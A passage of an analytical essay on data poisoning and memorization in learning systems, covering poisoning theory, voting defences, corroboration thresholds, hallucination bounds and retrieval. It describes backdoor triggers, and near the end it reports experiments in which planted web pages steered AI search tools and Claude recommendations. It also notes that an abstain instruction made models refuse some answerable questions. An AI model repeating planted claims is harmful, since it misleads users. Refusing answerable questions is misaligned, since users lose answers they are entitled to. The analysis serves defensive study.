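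The adversary breaks such a learner by removing every example of the target input. There are N/m of them on average, which matches the conjecture. In a training set of 5 million pages about 50,000 towns, each town has about 100 pages, and a model trained without a town's pages can only guess about that town.

If the developer now adds 5 million pages about 50,000 other towns, N and m both double, but the adversary still has to remove only 100 pages. Adding more honest pages about the original towns would raise that number. A case's protection depends on the number of honest examples of it, not on the size of the whole training set.

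Removing pages is an unrealistic attack on a model trained on web text, since people can publish pages much more easily than they can delete other people's. It also only makes the model's answer uncertain, whereas a contributor who wants to steer the model needs it to give a particular answer. But the condition that Wang and colleagues place on learners also limits how well they can resist attackers who only add pages. Suppose that 100 honest pages name A and somebody adds 100 similar pages that name B. Exchanging the two names gives the same collection of pages, apart from their order. A learner that ignores the order must therefore give A and B with equal probability, so the probability of A can't exceed 50%. In the case of the historian's town, a single false page is enough to impose this limit.

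Wang and colleagues also prove the conjecture for a task in which each class has one kind of input, and for one in which each class's examples are normally distributed around a different centre. In the second task, a question almost as close to a wrong centre as to the right one takes more clean examples to learn and fewer poisoned ones to spoil. No general proof or refutation seems to have appeared since. The lack of a general proof hardly matters for unrelated rare facts, because instance memorization is among the proved cases. The conjecture would be needed for questions that a model answers partly by generalizing from other data, where n could be much smaller than the number of inputs.

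If the conjecture is true, an existing defence called Deep Partition Aggregation is close to the best possible. It splits the training data into disjoint parts, trains a separate model on each and takes a majority vote. Inserting or removing one example affects only one model, so the winner stays the same as long as the number of such changes is less than half its lead. Wang and colleagues show that the defence reaches the conjectured limit, up to a constant factor, if the separate models are as data-efficient as possible. To test this in practice, they made the models more data-efficient by augmenting the training images (adding altered versions of them) in two datasets. This doubled the number of poisoned examples that the vote could provably tolerate on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and tripled it on GTSRB, a set of traffic signs, with similar accuracy.

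This is good for classes with thousands of photographs but does little for singletons. The historian's page is used to train only one of the separate models. The others have no training data about the town, so her page is unlikely to decide the vote, whether it is true or false.

### What learning theory proves about targeted poisoning

Other work examines how much error is unavoidable under instance-targeted poisoning. In this model, an adversary sees both the training set and the test question, and may then replace a share η of the training examples.

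Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, credit *Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning* (2021) with showing that learning remains possible if η, the fraction of training examples an adversary can replace, shrinks towards zero as the training set grows. This is less reassuring for rare cases because the result assumes a fixed data distribution, where every case eventually gets plenty of honest examples. A growing web corpus also takes in new towns, and some of those will have only one page.

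Hanneke and colleagues then show that when some rule in the learner's repertoire fits the data perfectly, the lowest achievable error is proportional to dη, where d is the repertoire's VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of cases that the rules can label in every possible combination. If the learner must be able to represent any combination of answers to a thousand unrelated yes-or-no questions, d is at least a thousand.

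The proof of the lower limit assumes one common case and d − 1 rare ones, each with frequency η/2. In a training set of n examples, a rare case then has ηn/2 examples on average. At least half the time it has no more than ηn, few enough for the adversary to relabel them all. The labels of the other cases give no information about this one, and the learner can't distinguish the original labels from changed ones.

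If the adversary controls η = 0.01% of a million examples, it can replace 100 of them. Suppose there are 1,000 rare cases with about 50 examples each, together 5% of the data. According to the proof, the error is then at least η(d − 1)/16, or about 0.6%, more than 60 times the share of the data that the adversary controls. The size of the effect is uncertain because Hanneke and colleagues prove only that the constant multiplying dη lies between 1/32 and 42.

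They obtain the upper limit with a scheme much like Deep Partition Aggregation, which can also certify how many training examples could be replaced without changing a prediction. This certificate only covers stability, so a model that always gives the same answer would earn a perfect one. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (2022) sets a stricter standard, requiring the learner to certify that its prediction is correct as long as the adversary controlled at most a stated share of the data and the true rule is one the learner can choose.

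This standard is very hard to meet for rare facts. Blum and Saless (2024), in *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks*, point out that the learner has to abstain whenever two rules both fit the training data perfectly but disagree on the question. A very flexible learner will nearly always have such a pair of rules for a new phrasing of the question about the founder, so it would avoid being steered on rare facts mainly by declining to answer. Blum and Saless propose a modified guarantee that can still apply in these situations.

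### Where the argument is weaker

Steering one rare case gives a contributor very little control over a model. In Feldman's Zipf example with 50,000 training examples, a singleton accounts on average for about one question in 106,000. To determine 1% of the model's answers, a contributor would have to be the only source for more than 1,000 singletons. The error in the theorem of Hanneke and colleagues also doesn't measure control over the whole model, because their adversary can prepare a new attack for each question. Replacing 100 examples is enough to attack any one of the 1,000 rare cases, but relabelling all 1,000 at once would take about 50,000 replacements.

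Still, how often people ask a question is a poor measure of the harm a wrong answer can do. A false dose for a rarely used drug may be dangerous even if only three people ask about it. An attacker can also invent a rare case. In a backdoor attack, the poisoned examples teach the model to misbehave when it sees a trigger, which may be a phrase that appears nowhere else in the training data. There are then no honest examples containing the trigger, however large the corpus is. This may be partly why *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) recommends counting poisoned examples in absolute terms instead of as a percentage.

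A cap on influence does help in contested cases, where the attacker has to overcome other evidence. Suppose a model with ε = 0.1 has learned the founder from enough honest pages to be right 90% of the time. If somebody alters the name on one of those pages, the probability of a wrong answer rises from 10% to at most 11%. Altering ten pages can raise it to at most 27%. The cap makes obscure facts harder to learn, but it protects the facts the model does learn.

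The protection is weakest when the evidence from honest contributors is divided. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) studies this with a coin of unknown bias. An adversary who already knows the result of the next toss changes a share η of the earlier tosses, and the learner has to predict the next toss from the altered series. If the coin is nearly fair, a few changes are enough to reverse the majority, so the adversary can make a learner that follows a fixed rule wrong almost every time.

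A learner can defend itself with randomness, for example by picking about 1/η of the tosses at random and following their majority, which limits the extra error to about √η. With d coins, the adversary can concentrate on the tosses of the relevant coin, where its share is about dη, and the extra error becomes about √(dη). If dη is 1%, the extra error is about 10%, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For data without conflicts, the error grows only in proportion to dη. Conflicts matter because one liar may decide the outcome when ten honest sources are split five to five, but has little influence when they agree.

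The assumption of M equally likely names is also unrealistic. A language model has learned roughly what people were called in that region and century, and might give little weight to a page that names Napoleon. This makes implausible lies harder but plausible ones easier. If only 100 names are plausible, presumably including that of the historian's great-grandfather, the minimum for 90% accuracy at ε = 1 falls from ten mentions to five, for honest contributors and colluders alike.

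The assumption most open to challenge is that the learner can't tell independent sources from colluding ones. If it could, it could accept ten honest pages and reject ten coordinated ones. For any learner, the success rates of the two groups can differ by at most the total variation distance between the distributions of training sets they produce, which is the largest difference in the probability of any event. If that distance is 0.3 and honest contributors succeed 90% of the time, colluders still succeed at least 60% of the time. A good check of independence could make the distance much larger, but only when the learner has at least two sources to compare. With a single page, it would need some other evidence that the author is honest.

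## The view that the necessity results bind real models only loosely

Feldman's theorem applies to a learner that cannot work out rare answers from its other data, does not know how common each case is, and has a fixed amount of data. Developers of language models can relax each of these conditions to some extent, which reduces the loss from capping memorization. In reviewing this literature, Liu, Fan and Gündüz (2026), in *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure*, also object that some proofs of necessity depend on how one measures memorization, and warn against interpreting the necessity of memorization too broadly.

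### Answers that a model can infer

The loss from capping the memorization score depends on p, the probability of a singleton's most likely answer given the rest of the data. With ten equally likely answers, p is 0.1, and a cap of 0.05 causes a loss of about 6.8 percentage points under Zipf's law. If p were 0.9, the same cap would cause a loss of only 0.4 points.

Better models probably have a higher p on many questions. A weak model may have to memorize that a little-used drug damages the liver, while a stronger one could infer it from the drug's chemistry. The same page about the drug then has a lower memorization score for the stronger model. A contributor who falsely calls the drug harmless also has a harder time steering the stronger model, because her claim contradicts what it would have predicted without her.

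Defenders of necessity can reply that p varies greatly between questions. A model may infer from a general's career that he was born within a certain thirty-year span, but that leaves about 11,000 possible birth dates, and nothing else in the data favours one over another. Suppose that a model can infer nine-tenths of its singletons with certainty and the remaining tenth not at all. The cap then lowers overall accuracy by only about 0.8 points, but the whole loss falls on that tenth, which usually includes facts such as who founded a small town. The model is right about facts in that tenth at most 5% of the time.

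An experiment by Arpit and colleagues gives little support to the claim that a model can do without memorizing real labels, although it seems to count against Feldman. They found that some regularization techniques made a neural network worse at fitting random labels without making it much less accurate on real ones, and concluded that learning doesn't require memorization. Feldman points out that on real labels nearly all of their networks still fitted the training data almost perfectly but reached at most 78% accuracy on new data, a gap large enough to mean that they were still memorizing many labels. Only two techniques noticeably reduced training accuracy on real labels, to around 97%, and with those two, accuracy on new data fell as the network became worse at fitting random labels.

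### Frequencies that leave a gap

Memorizing singletons is worthwhile in Feldman's model because some of them come from cases with frequencies around 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. He also proves an upper bound on τ₁, the expected frequency of a singleton, when there are no such cases. Let θ be a frequency of at most 1/(2n), β the share of the data that comes from cases no more frequent than θ, and t = ln(1/(θβ)) + 2. If no case has a frequency between θ and t/n, then τ₁ is at most 2θ.

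For example, if n = 50,000, θ = 1/(2n²) (one in 5 billion), and β = 0.5, then t is about 25. The condition requires every case either to be rarer than one in 5 billion or to appear at least 25 times in the training set on average. A case that appears 25 times on average has only about a 3 or 4 in 10 billion chance of appearing exactly once. A singleton is therefore almost certainly one of the extremely rare cases, and nobody is likely to ask about it again. Even a learner that gets every singleton wrong loses at most 1/n in accuracy, or one question in 50,000.

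Data that follow Zipf's law have no such gap. With 50,000 cases and 50,000 examples, about 16% of the data comes from cases with frequencies between 1/(3n) and 2/n, where the gap would have to be. But a developer might be able to create something like this gap by collecting about 25 independent sources on every case users are likely to ask about. This would work for many drugs and minor officials, but not for the historian's town if she is the only person who has written about its founding.

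The other way to weaken the theorem is to tell the learner which cases are common. In Feldman's example with atypical cases and outliers, a learner that knows this can ignore the outliers and lose at most 1/n in accuracy. A company that runs a chatbot can get this kind of knowledge by counting how often its users ask about a given town. These counts predict future questions better than the number of training pages about the town does.

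Such counts do little to limit steering, because a developer who knows that people often ask about the town still doesn't know who founded it. They would help mainly by showing the developer where to look for a second source.

### More examples of each case

When a model has more examples of a case, it must retain less irrelevant information about them. Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu call this retained information excess memorization. Their main task is to tell a cluster from background noise. Each example has d coordinates, each equal to λ times the corresponding coordinate of the cluster's centre, plus noise. When λ is small, two members of the same cluster resemble each other only faintly.

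Their proof uses a strong data processing inequality. Under the ordinary inequality, processing data can't create information, so a model can't contain more information about a future question than about the training examples it learned from. When the examples and the question are only weakly related, the strong version limits the model's information about the question to a small fraction ρ of its information about the examples. A model with a low error rate needs some minimum amount of information about the question, so its information about the examples must be at least 1/ρ times that minimum. Part of that information is about the cluster's centre, which the model legitimately needs, and a second inequality of the same kind limits the size of that part.

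For k examples of the cluster and an error rate of at most α, Feldman and colleagues obtain

excess memorization ≥ (1 − λ²)/(λ⁴k) · (1 − 2α) · log((1 − α)/α).

They choose λ proportional to d^(−1/4), which makes the cluster just distinct enough to learn from one example, and the bound is proportional to d/k. With d = 10,000, λ = 0.2 and a 10% error rate, the minimum is about 1,500 bits for one example, 150 for ten and 15 for a hundred. The minimum falls with more examples because a learner can average them, which cancels some of the noise. Each coordinate of the average is more informative than the same coordinate of a single example, so the learner can keep fewer coordinates.

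The decline can be much faster. In the clustering task of Brown and colleagues, where members of a cluster share fixed values at a few positions, the minimum is proportional to d/4ᵏ, so each additional example divides it by four. A second example helps this much because any position where two members differ can't be fixed. In another task with yes-or-no coordinates, the minimum drops to nearly zero once the learner has somewhat more than √d examples, because a majority vote on each coordinate then recovers the cluster's centre almost exactly.

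Eliminating singletons is not enough to eliminate excess memorization, however. With 50,000 equally common clusters and 50,000 examples, over a third of the clusters appear exactly once. With 540,000 examples, only about 11 clusters do, so the older proof by Brown and colleagues, which counts only singletons, gives a very small lower bound on memorization. But most clusters then have around eleven examples each, and in the main task a model must still retain roughly an eleventh as much about each cluster as it would from a single example.

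Having eleven examples limits a single contributor's control much more than these figures suggest. Excess memorization counts irrelevant details that the model retains, whereas a contributor's control depends on whether she can change the answer. If eleven independent pages name the town's founder and one of them is false, it contradicts the other ten, however many details of each page the model has kept.

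All this assumes that new data cover cases already seen. If every new batch of web pages also introduces new towns, there may always be cases with few examples. The table below gives results calculated with Zipf frequencies. The last column is the share of future questions that a learner misses by getting every singleton wrong.

| Training examples | Number of cases | Singletons | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
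| 50,000 | 50,000 | 8,500 | 8 points |
| 5 million | 50,000 | 7 | 0.001 points |
| 5 million | 500,000 | 129,000 | 3.5 points |
| 5 million | 5 million | 700,000 | 5.9 points |

If the number of cases stays the same, a hundred times as much data nearly eliminates the problem. If the number of cases grows as fast as the data, the loss falls only from 8 points to 5.9, and there are many more singletons. The third row, in which the number of cases grows with the square root of the data, is perhaps the most realistic. Linguists have found that the number of distinct words in a text grows at about this rate, a pattern known as Heaps' law. Words are only a rough guide to facts, but it would be surprising if the web ran out of new obscure facts before new words. Someone who wants to influence a model through singletons will probably still find plenty.

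### Compressed models that do not reveal their training data

The technical objection comes from a dispute about a different measure of memorization, conditional mutual information (CMI). Suppose a coin toss for each of n pairs of examples decides which of the two goes into the training set. CMI is the number of bits that the trained model reveals about the coin tosses to an observer who can see all the pairs. It is zero if the observer can't tell training examples from unused ones, and n if the observer can identify every training example.

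Attias and colleagues studied CMI in stochastic convex optimization, where a learner searches for the parameters that minimize a bowl-shaped average loss. They constructed problems in which, for every sufficiently accurate learner, some data distribution makes the learner reveal a large part of its training set. This result looks like another proof that memorization is necessary.

In *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization*, Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi (2025) reply that for every such learner there is a second one that doesn't memorize and has a comparable generalization error, whatever the data distribution. They build it by compressing the first learner's model. A random projection maps its parameters to a space with far fewer dimensions, quantization rounds the result to a limited set of values, and a third step maps it back to the original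 space. The rounded version has too few possible values to reveal much about the coin tosses.

This works because these problems need enormously many parameters. In the construction by Attias and colleagues, the number grows at least as fast as n⁴ log n, which is already in the trillions for a thousand examples. Most of the parameter space contributes nothing to the learner's performance but can hold traces of individual examples, which compression removes. Liu and colleagues show that if the CMI is small relative to n, an observer who labels, say, 30% of the training examples as training data will also wrongly label nearly 30% of the unused examples that way.

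The result is a good reason not to treat information in a model's parameters as proof that the task required it. But it is hard to apply to rare facts. Sefidgaran and colleagues define generalization error as the difference between a model's loss on new data and its loss on the training data. A model that ignores its training data has, on average, the same loss on both, so comparable generalization error does not by itself imply comparable accuracy.

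Unpredictable labels are also hard to compress. If each town's founder is equally likely to have any of 10,000 names, a model that correctly names the founders of 9,200 towns has to contain about 13 bits per town, or about 122,000 bits in total. Its answers also reveal which pages it was trained on. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two towns has its only page included in the training set. If the model can name one town's founder but can only guess the other's, anyone who knows both pages can tell which one was included.

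The memorization score depends only on the model's answers, not on its parameters. If a compressed model still gives the historian's answer, and could not have done so without her page, it has memorized that answer as much as the original did. Feldman and colleagues likewise assume nothing about how a model represents what it has learned. The algorithm that comes close to their lower bound is a kind of compression, since it keeps only about d/k coordinates of the average, and their theorem implies that no compression could go much further without losing accuracy.

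The objection is therefore strongest against general claims that accurate models must reveal their training data. It barely weakens the argument about arbitrary facts.

### Memorized features in new combinations

A learner that memorizes rare features can also use them in new combinations, a benefit that Feldman's formula leaves out. In the linear model of *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, each input contains a few features from a long list, and feature frequencies fall off as a power law. The correct label is the sum of the coefficients of the features present, each with a plus or minus sign. The learner must estimate these coefficients. Since there are many more features than training examples, many sets of coefficients fit the data equally well, and the learner chooses the one with the smallest sum of squares.

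A learner of this kind can recover a feature that appears only once. Suppose two common features have coefficients of 2 and 3, which the learner knows from many other examples. One training example combines them with a feature that appears nowhere else, all with plus signs, and has the label 9. The rare feature's coefficient must be 4. If an example contains two such features, the learner can infer only the sum of their coefficients and splits it evenly between them, which is usually wrong. The paper's main technical step is a proof that, under suitable conditions, few examples contain more than one rare feature, so the learner can recover almost all the features in its training data.

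Small experiments with neural networks gave similar results. In one, networks had to add the digits in three handwritten images, and some digits were rarer than others in training. A network that processed each image separately before combining them handled new combinations well, while one that processed all three images together did significantly worse. The researchers then added characters from other alphabets, each of which appeared exactly once in training. The network that processed images separately could handle new inputs with two such characters, but only if it had memorized its training data. Strong weight decay, a common form of regularization, prevented this.

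These results support both sides. In Feldman's model, every pair of rare features would need its own training example. A learner that can combine features needs only one example per feature, so 1,000 examples can be enough for all 499,500 pairs. Most rare combinations are then predictable from the rest of the data, as those who think the theorem binds loosely would hope. But this works only if the learner memorizes the 1,000 features, and a cap that prevented it from memorizing them would increase error far more than Feldman's formula suggests.

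Combining features also extends the influence of each example. If somebody changes the label in the example above from 9 to 15, the learner infers a coefficient of 10 instead of 4 for the rare feature. The common features keep their coefficients, because other examples determine them, but every prediction that involves the rare feature is off by 6. A contributor who supplies 10 of the 1,000 rare features can affect 9,945 pairs, or about 2% of all pairs. For combinations of five features, she can affect about 5%.

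Coordinated errors are worse than accidental ones here. If the coefficients of four rare features have independent random errors of typical size σ, the errors partly cancel, and their sum is typically about 2σ. If four contributors each shift a coefficient by σ in an agreed direction, the total error can reach 4σ.

How far this applies to language models is uncertain, since the theory covers a linear model and the experiments used simple images. A language model that has learned a false founder from the historian's page might also give wrong answers about where the town's founder was born or which other towns he founded, because it would recall facts about the wrong man. Or it might use the name she gave only when asked directly who founded the town.

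## The view that influence can be capped at an acceptable cost

Even with far more data, some cases will have only one or two sources. A model that is right about those cases has to depend on whoever supplied them. People who think influence can still be capped usually accept some loss on the rarest cases and look for designs that keep the loss small. A system could wait for a second source or decline to answer. It could also look up rare facts in a store outside the model, or combine the votes of many separately trained models.

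### Waiting for more than one source

A corroboration threshold k is the number of independent contributors that must give the same answer before a model adopts it. With k = 2, the model would not name the town's founder until someone other than the historian had named the same man. A single contributor could not plant a false answer, however she worded her page, because at least k contributors would have to act together.

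In return, the model gives up every case with fewer than k mentions. If case i has frequency αᵢ, the share of questions it can't answer is

Σᵢ αᵢ · Pr[Binomial(n, αᵢ) < k],

where the second factor is the probability that a case of this frequency appears fewer than k times in n training examples. With Zipf's law, 50,000 cases, 50,000 examples and a different contributor behind every mention, the formula gives these figures:

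| Threshold k | Questions about cases with fewer than k mentions | Cost of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | none |
| 2 | 25% | 8 points |
| 3 | 29% | 12 points |
| 5 | 35% | 18 points |
| 10 | 41% | 24 points |
| 100 | 62% | 45 points |

The 17% in the first row are questions about cases that never appear in the training data, so the model gets them wrong with or without a threshold. The first two rows agree with Feldman's figures for yes-or-no questions, which are half as large because a guess between two answers is right half the time. The other rows extend the calculation beyond his paper.

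The share of questions lost grows roughly with the logarithm of the threshold k. Raising the threshold from k to k + 1 gives up the cases with exactly k mentions. Under Zipf's law, the number of such cases falls roughly as 1/k², and the number of questions about each is proportional to k, so together they account for a share of questions proportional to 1/k. In this example the share is about 1/(11.4k), where 11.4 is approximately ln 50,000 + 0.58, so requiring a second source loses more than requiring any later one. The sum 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/k is roughly ln k, so each doubling of the threshold loses about 6 percentage points.

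This loss, like the loss from ignoring singletons, shrinks if the data grow faster than the number of cases. With 5 million examples of 500,000 cases, the loss from a threshold of ten is about 16 points instead of 24.

Whether losing 8 points is acceptable depends on the alternative. Under differential privacy with ε = 1 and 10,000 possible names, a model needs at least ten mentions to be right 90% of the time. In the Zipf example, a threshold of ten loses 24 points, while a threshold of two loses 8 and is enough to stop a lone liar.

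It can do so because it limits steering without limiting influence. Suppose k = 2 and the historian's page is already in the training data. Adding a second page with the same name makes the model answer when it would otherwise have stayed silent, so that page's influence is close to 1, which uniform stability and differential privacy would both forbid. But the second contributor can't choose the name, because she can only confirm the historian's or leave the model silent. A contributor may also be able to silence a model that already has an answer, if the developer makes it withdraw answers that other pages contradict.

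This assumes that the k contributors are independent. *Вэнс укусил Трампа и заразил его бешенством* (Antipov, June 2026) reports that Reddit users, as an experiment, used fake posts, screenshots and a fake website to get AI search tools to accept an absurd invented story. A tool that treated those as separate sources would have counted many in agreement.

Honest sources are often not independent either. If a developer counts a newspaper that relied on the historian as a second source, the historian still controls what the model learns. If the developer doesn't count it, they may never find a second source. So the table's figures are too low for facts whose sources all trace back to one person.

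Capping influence is also hard in practice because ordinary training has no step that counts contributors. A developer would have to extract claims from billions of documents, match the ones about the same case and delete those with too little support.

### Saying "I don't know"

A threshold is useful only if the model gives no answer below it, but language models often guess instead. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

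Feldman's theorem counts an abstention as an error, but the two have very different consequences for a user. If a model declines to give the dose of a rare drug, the user will look it up, but a user who is given a wrong dose may take it. If a model may abstain, a cap on influence reduces the number of questions it answers but need not make any of its answers false.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves that models trained only to predict text can't be this cautious. The paper considers arbitrary facts, which a learner can't work out from other facts. It calls a model calibrated if the statements the model generates with a given probability occur, on average, about that often in real text. Training a model to predict text pushes it towards calibration.

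The argument starts from Alan Turing and I. J. Good's estimate of how much a sample has missed. If we remove one example at random from the training set, the probability that it was a singleton, meaning that it appeared only once, is the share of singletons in the set. This is also the probability that a randomly drawn example is new to a learner that has seen all the others. So if 20% of the facts in the training data appear only once, about 20% of the facts in future text will be new.

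A calibrated model must therefore produce statements from outside its training data about 20% of the time. It cannot identify which of these are true, and false possibilities vastly outnumber true ones, so nearly all of these statements are false. Kalai and Vempala conclude that the hallucination rate is at least about the share of facts seen once, minus a measure of miscalibration. They find no such statistical reason for errors about facts that appear many times or about systematic facts such as arithmetic.

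The 2025 paper extends the result to models that answer questions and may say "I don't know". Let s be the singleton rate, which is the share of training examples that are the only one to answer their question, and let E be the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question. Then, with at least 99% probability,

error ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln n)/√n − miscalibration.

For birthdays, E is 364. With a singleton rate of 20% and 100 million training examples, a perfectly calibrated model errs on at least 18.0% of questions. Kalai and colleagues also construct a calibrated learner whose error rate is at most 20.1% with the same numbers, so the lower bound is nearly exact.

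The errors are on questions whose answers never appeared in the training data. The share of singletons only estimates how common such questions are, so the result does not prove that models get the singletons themselves wrong. In the Zipf example, 17% of training examples are singletons and, as the estimate predicts, 17% of future questions are about unseen cases. Only 8% of future questions are about the singletons.

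A model can therefore stop hallucinating and lose almost no correct answers, because it only has to decline the 17%, where nearly all its guesses would have been wrong. Preventing a single source from steering it loses many more correct answers, because the model must also decline the 8%, where it would usually have been right.

The first kind is clearly possible. Kalai and colleagues point out that a database of questions and answers that returns "I don't know" to everything else never hallucinates. It is badly calibrated in their sense, but its users have no reason to mind. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), an experimental follow-up, reports a partial version of this in a trained model, where deliberately shifting probabilities towards facts the model has learned well reduces hallucination.

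Kalai and colleagues think that models keep guessing after further training because developers optimize them for tests that reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for saying "I don't know". They propose that test questions state a confidence target t, with one point for a right answer, none for "I don't know" and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. Answering then raises a model's expected score only if its confidence is above t.

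With a target like this, a model could apply different standards to single sources. Suppose the historian has a 70% chance of being right. At t = 0.5, the penalty is 1 point, and repeating her answer earns 0.4 points on average. At t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points, and repeating her answer loses 0.2 points on average, so the model does better by not answering.

This works against honest mistakes but does poorly against a careful liar. If 95% of single-source pages are right, a model that can't tell them apart should be 95% confident in each of them, including the planted ones. It would repeat a planted founder even at t = 0.9. Its confidence would fall only if lies became common or the page contained some sign of the lie.

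Telling a model to abstain when it lacks evidence can also make it refuse questions it could have answered. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) reports a 50-question test in which this instruction eliminated hallucination in two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, but made them refuse 10% of such questions. The test is too small and the models too old to show how often current models would do the same.

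### Voting among separately trained models

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) introduced the voting defence that Wang and colleagues showed to be nearly optimal if their conjecture holds. The defence divides the training data among V separately trained voters using a hash function, a fixed rule that turns an example's content into a number. Each example's assignment depends only on its own content, so adding or deleting one example doesn't move any of the others.

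Each such change therefore affects at most one vote. At worst, that vote moves from the winner to the runner-up, which shrinks the lead by two. If the lead is g votes, the answer stays the same after any g/2 changes, rounded down (or (g − 1)/2 if the runner-up would win a tie). With 700 votes for one founder and 200 for another, the lead is 500, so the answer stays the same after any 249 changes, whoever would win a tie. Rewriting an example counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion. The lead can't exceed V, so no answer can be certified against more than V/2 changes.

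More voters allow larger certificates, but each voter then has less data. Levine and Feizi measured the trade-off on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10. The last column gives the number of changes at which half the test images are still certain to be classified correctly.

| Dataset | Voters | Accuracy of one voter | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
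| MNIST | 1,200 | 77% | 96% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 50% | 93% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35% | 56% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23% | 45% | none |

The design works very well on the digits. With 1,200 voters, each learns from about 50 images, and the vote is still 96% accurate. The photographs are harder to learn from a few examples, so adding voters reduces both accuracy and protection.

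A variant does much better on CIFAR-10 by assuming that an attacker can change labels but not images. All voters can then learn what photographs look like from the full set, and the developer splits only the labels among them. With 1,000 voters and about 50 labels each, the vote reaches 89% accuracy, and for half the test images, changing 392 labels would not change the result.

By analogy, a developer could train every voter on a trusted body of text and split only the rest among them. All the voters would learn the language and the common facts, so voting would reduce accuracy only slightly on ordinary questions. But this doesn't help with questions about the town. The historian's page would still reach only one voter unless it were in the trusted text, where nothing would cap her influence.

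The result then depends on how the developer counts abstentions. Suppose 999 of 1,000 voters say "I don't know". If abstentions count as answers, "I don't know" wins by 999 to 1. If they don't, the single informed voter decides, so the historian controls the answer. The lead is then one vote, and the certificate covers zero changes.

The developer can compromise by requiring a minimum number of votes for a name, which is another form of corroboration threshold. Ten accurate pages about a town will usually land in ten different parts. If the voters for those parts agree and the rest abstain, the answer stays the same even if four or five votes change, depending on how ties are broken. This protects a fairly obscure town well, and nobody has to identify the false pages.

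*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) describes a successor to the design. The successor improves the certificates by using each example in several voters. A singleton reaches several voters instead of one, but the number of voters rises in the same proportion, so the historian's share of the vote is no larger than before.

The certificate Levine and Feizi describe counts examples, so a historian with fifty pages could influence up to fifty voters. A developer could instead send everything on one website to the same voter. The guarantee would then hold per site, and a liar would have to set up many sites to get around it.

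For a large language model, the greater difficulty is probably that each of the thousand voters would be much weaker, having trained on only a thousandth of the data, and that every question would have to go to all of them. The total amount of training need not rise, since the data is divided among the voters.

### Memory outside the main model

A developer can store rare facts outside the model instead of making the model forget them. In retrieval, the system searches a collection of documents for each question and passes the best matches to the model, which answers from them. Kalai and Vempala mention retrieval as a remedy for hallucination, and note that it could help even if the collection contained nothing beyond the training data.

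Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, store rare knowledge in parameters separate from the main model. They sorted 3.2 billion web documents by topic into 16 clusters, then repeatedly split each cluster into 16 more until they had four levels, the lowest with 65,536 clusters. Each cluster can have its own block of parameters, called a memory. Training on a document updates the main model and the memories for that document's topic. When a user asks a question, the system fetches the memories for the question's topic and adds them to the main model.

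The separation helps with rare facts because documents on other topics no longer overwrite them. When the researchers asked models for the atomic numbers of chemical elements, an ordinary model with 1.4 billion parameters was right for 17% of the elements that appear least often in the training data. With memories that added about 10% to its size, it was right for 83%.

Pouransari and colleagues suggest that a developer could remove or correct knowledge by deleting or editing a memory, and could link ownership of training data to ownership of the memories built from it. They present only preliminary results on blocking memories. The memories are also too coarse to isolate one contributor. At the lowest level, a cluster contains about 49,000 documents on average, so deleting its memory would remove the historian's page along with tens of thousands of others.

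The design protects rare facts from being overwritten. This doesn't cap influence, and it probably gives the author of a rare page more influence than ordinary training would. Even the least common chemical elements appear on a great many pages, so the experiment doesn't show what happens to singletons.

Feldman's theorem also applies to retrieval, because it covers any procedure that turns examples into answers. If a system names the right founder only because the historian's page is in its index, that page has a high memorization score, wherever the system stores the name. A model's parameters could satisfy strict differential privacy while its answer depended entirely on one retrieved page.

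### Who controls a retrieved answer

Recent experiments suggest that retrieval shifts control to whoever wrote the retrieved page. In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, BBC journalist Germain describes publishing a page on his own website that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs, based on a contest that never took place. Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claim within 24 hours, according to Scientific American's interview with him, *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. Anthropic's Claude did not present the claim as true.

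This case was uncontested because nobody else had written about the subject. A journalist at Business Insider then tried to take the title with a page about a later contest, and failed. Germain thinks this was mainly because the system counted other pages as support for his claim, including his own BBC article, which repeated the claim to say that it was false.

Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, reports another experiment that suggests the same conclusion. Researchers posted about an invented concept on sites that AI search tools often cite, and four tools cited it within a week. Their posts on other topics mostly had no effect. Competing pages on those topics are one plausible explanation.

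Competing sources don't always prevent a single source from changing an answer. Researchers in Australia altered one of the sources that two Claude models used for recommendations so that it promoted a chosen option. Excélsior's *¿Se puede engañar a una IA?* reports that the option came first in 62 of 124 trials, compared with none of 160 trials with unaltered sources. Altering that one page therefore had an influence of about 0.5. Presenting the option as the winner of a ranking generally worked better than instructing the model to recommend it.

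Luo and Chen tested 12 models on 225 products by replacing real brands with invented ones in search results. Levante-EMV's *Una sola página web falsa basta para engañar a los robots* (2026) reports that altering one page led models to recommend the invented brand in up to 27% of tests, and altering the top three results raised this to as much as 73.8%. The models were more vulnerable when they had little prior information about the product, as one would expect if that information competes with the search results.

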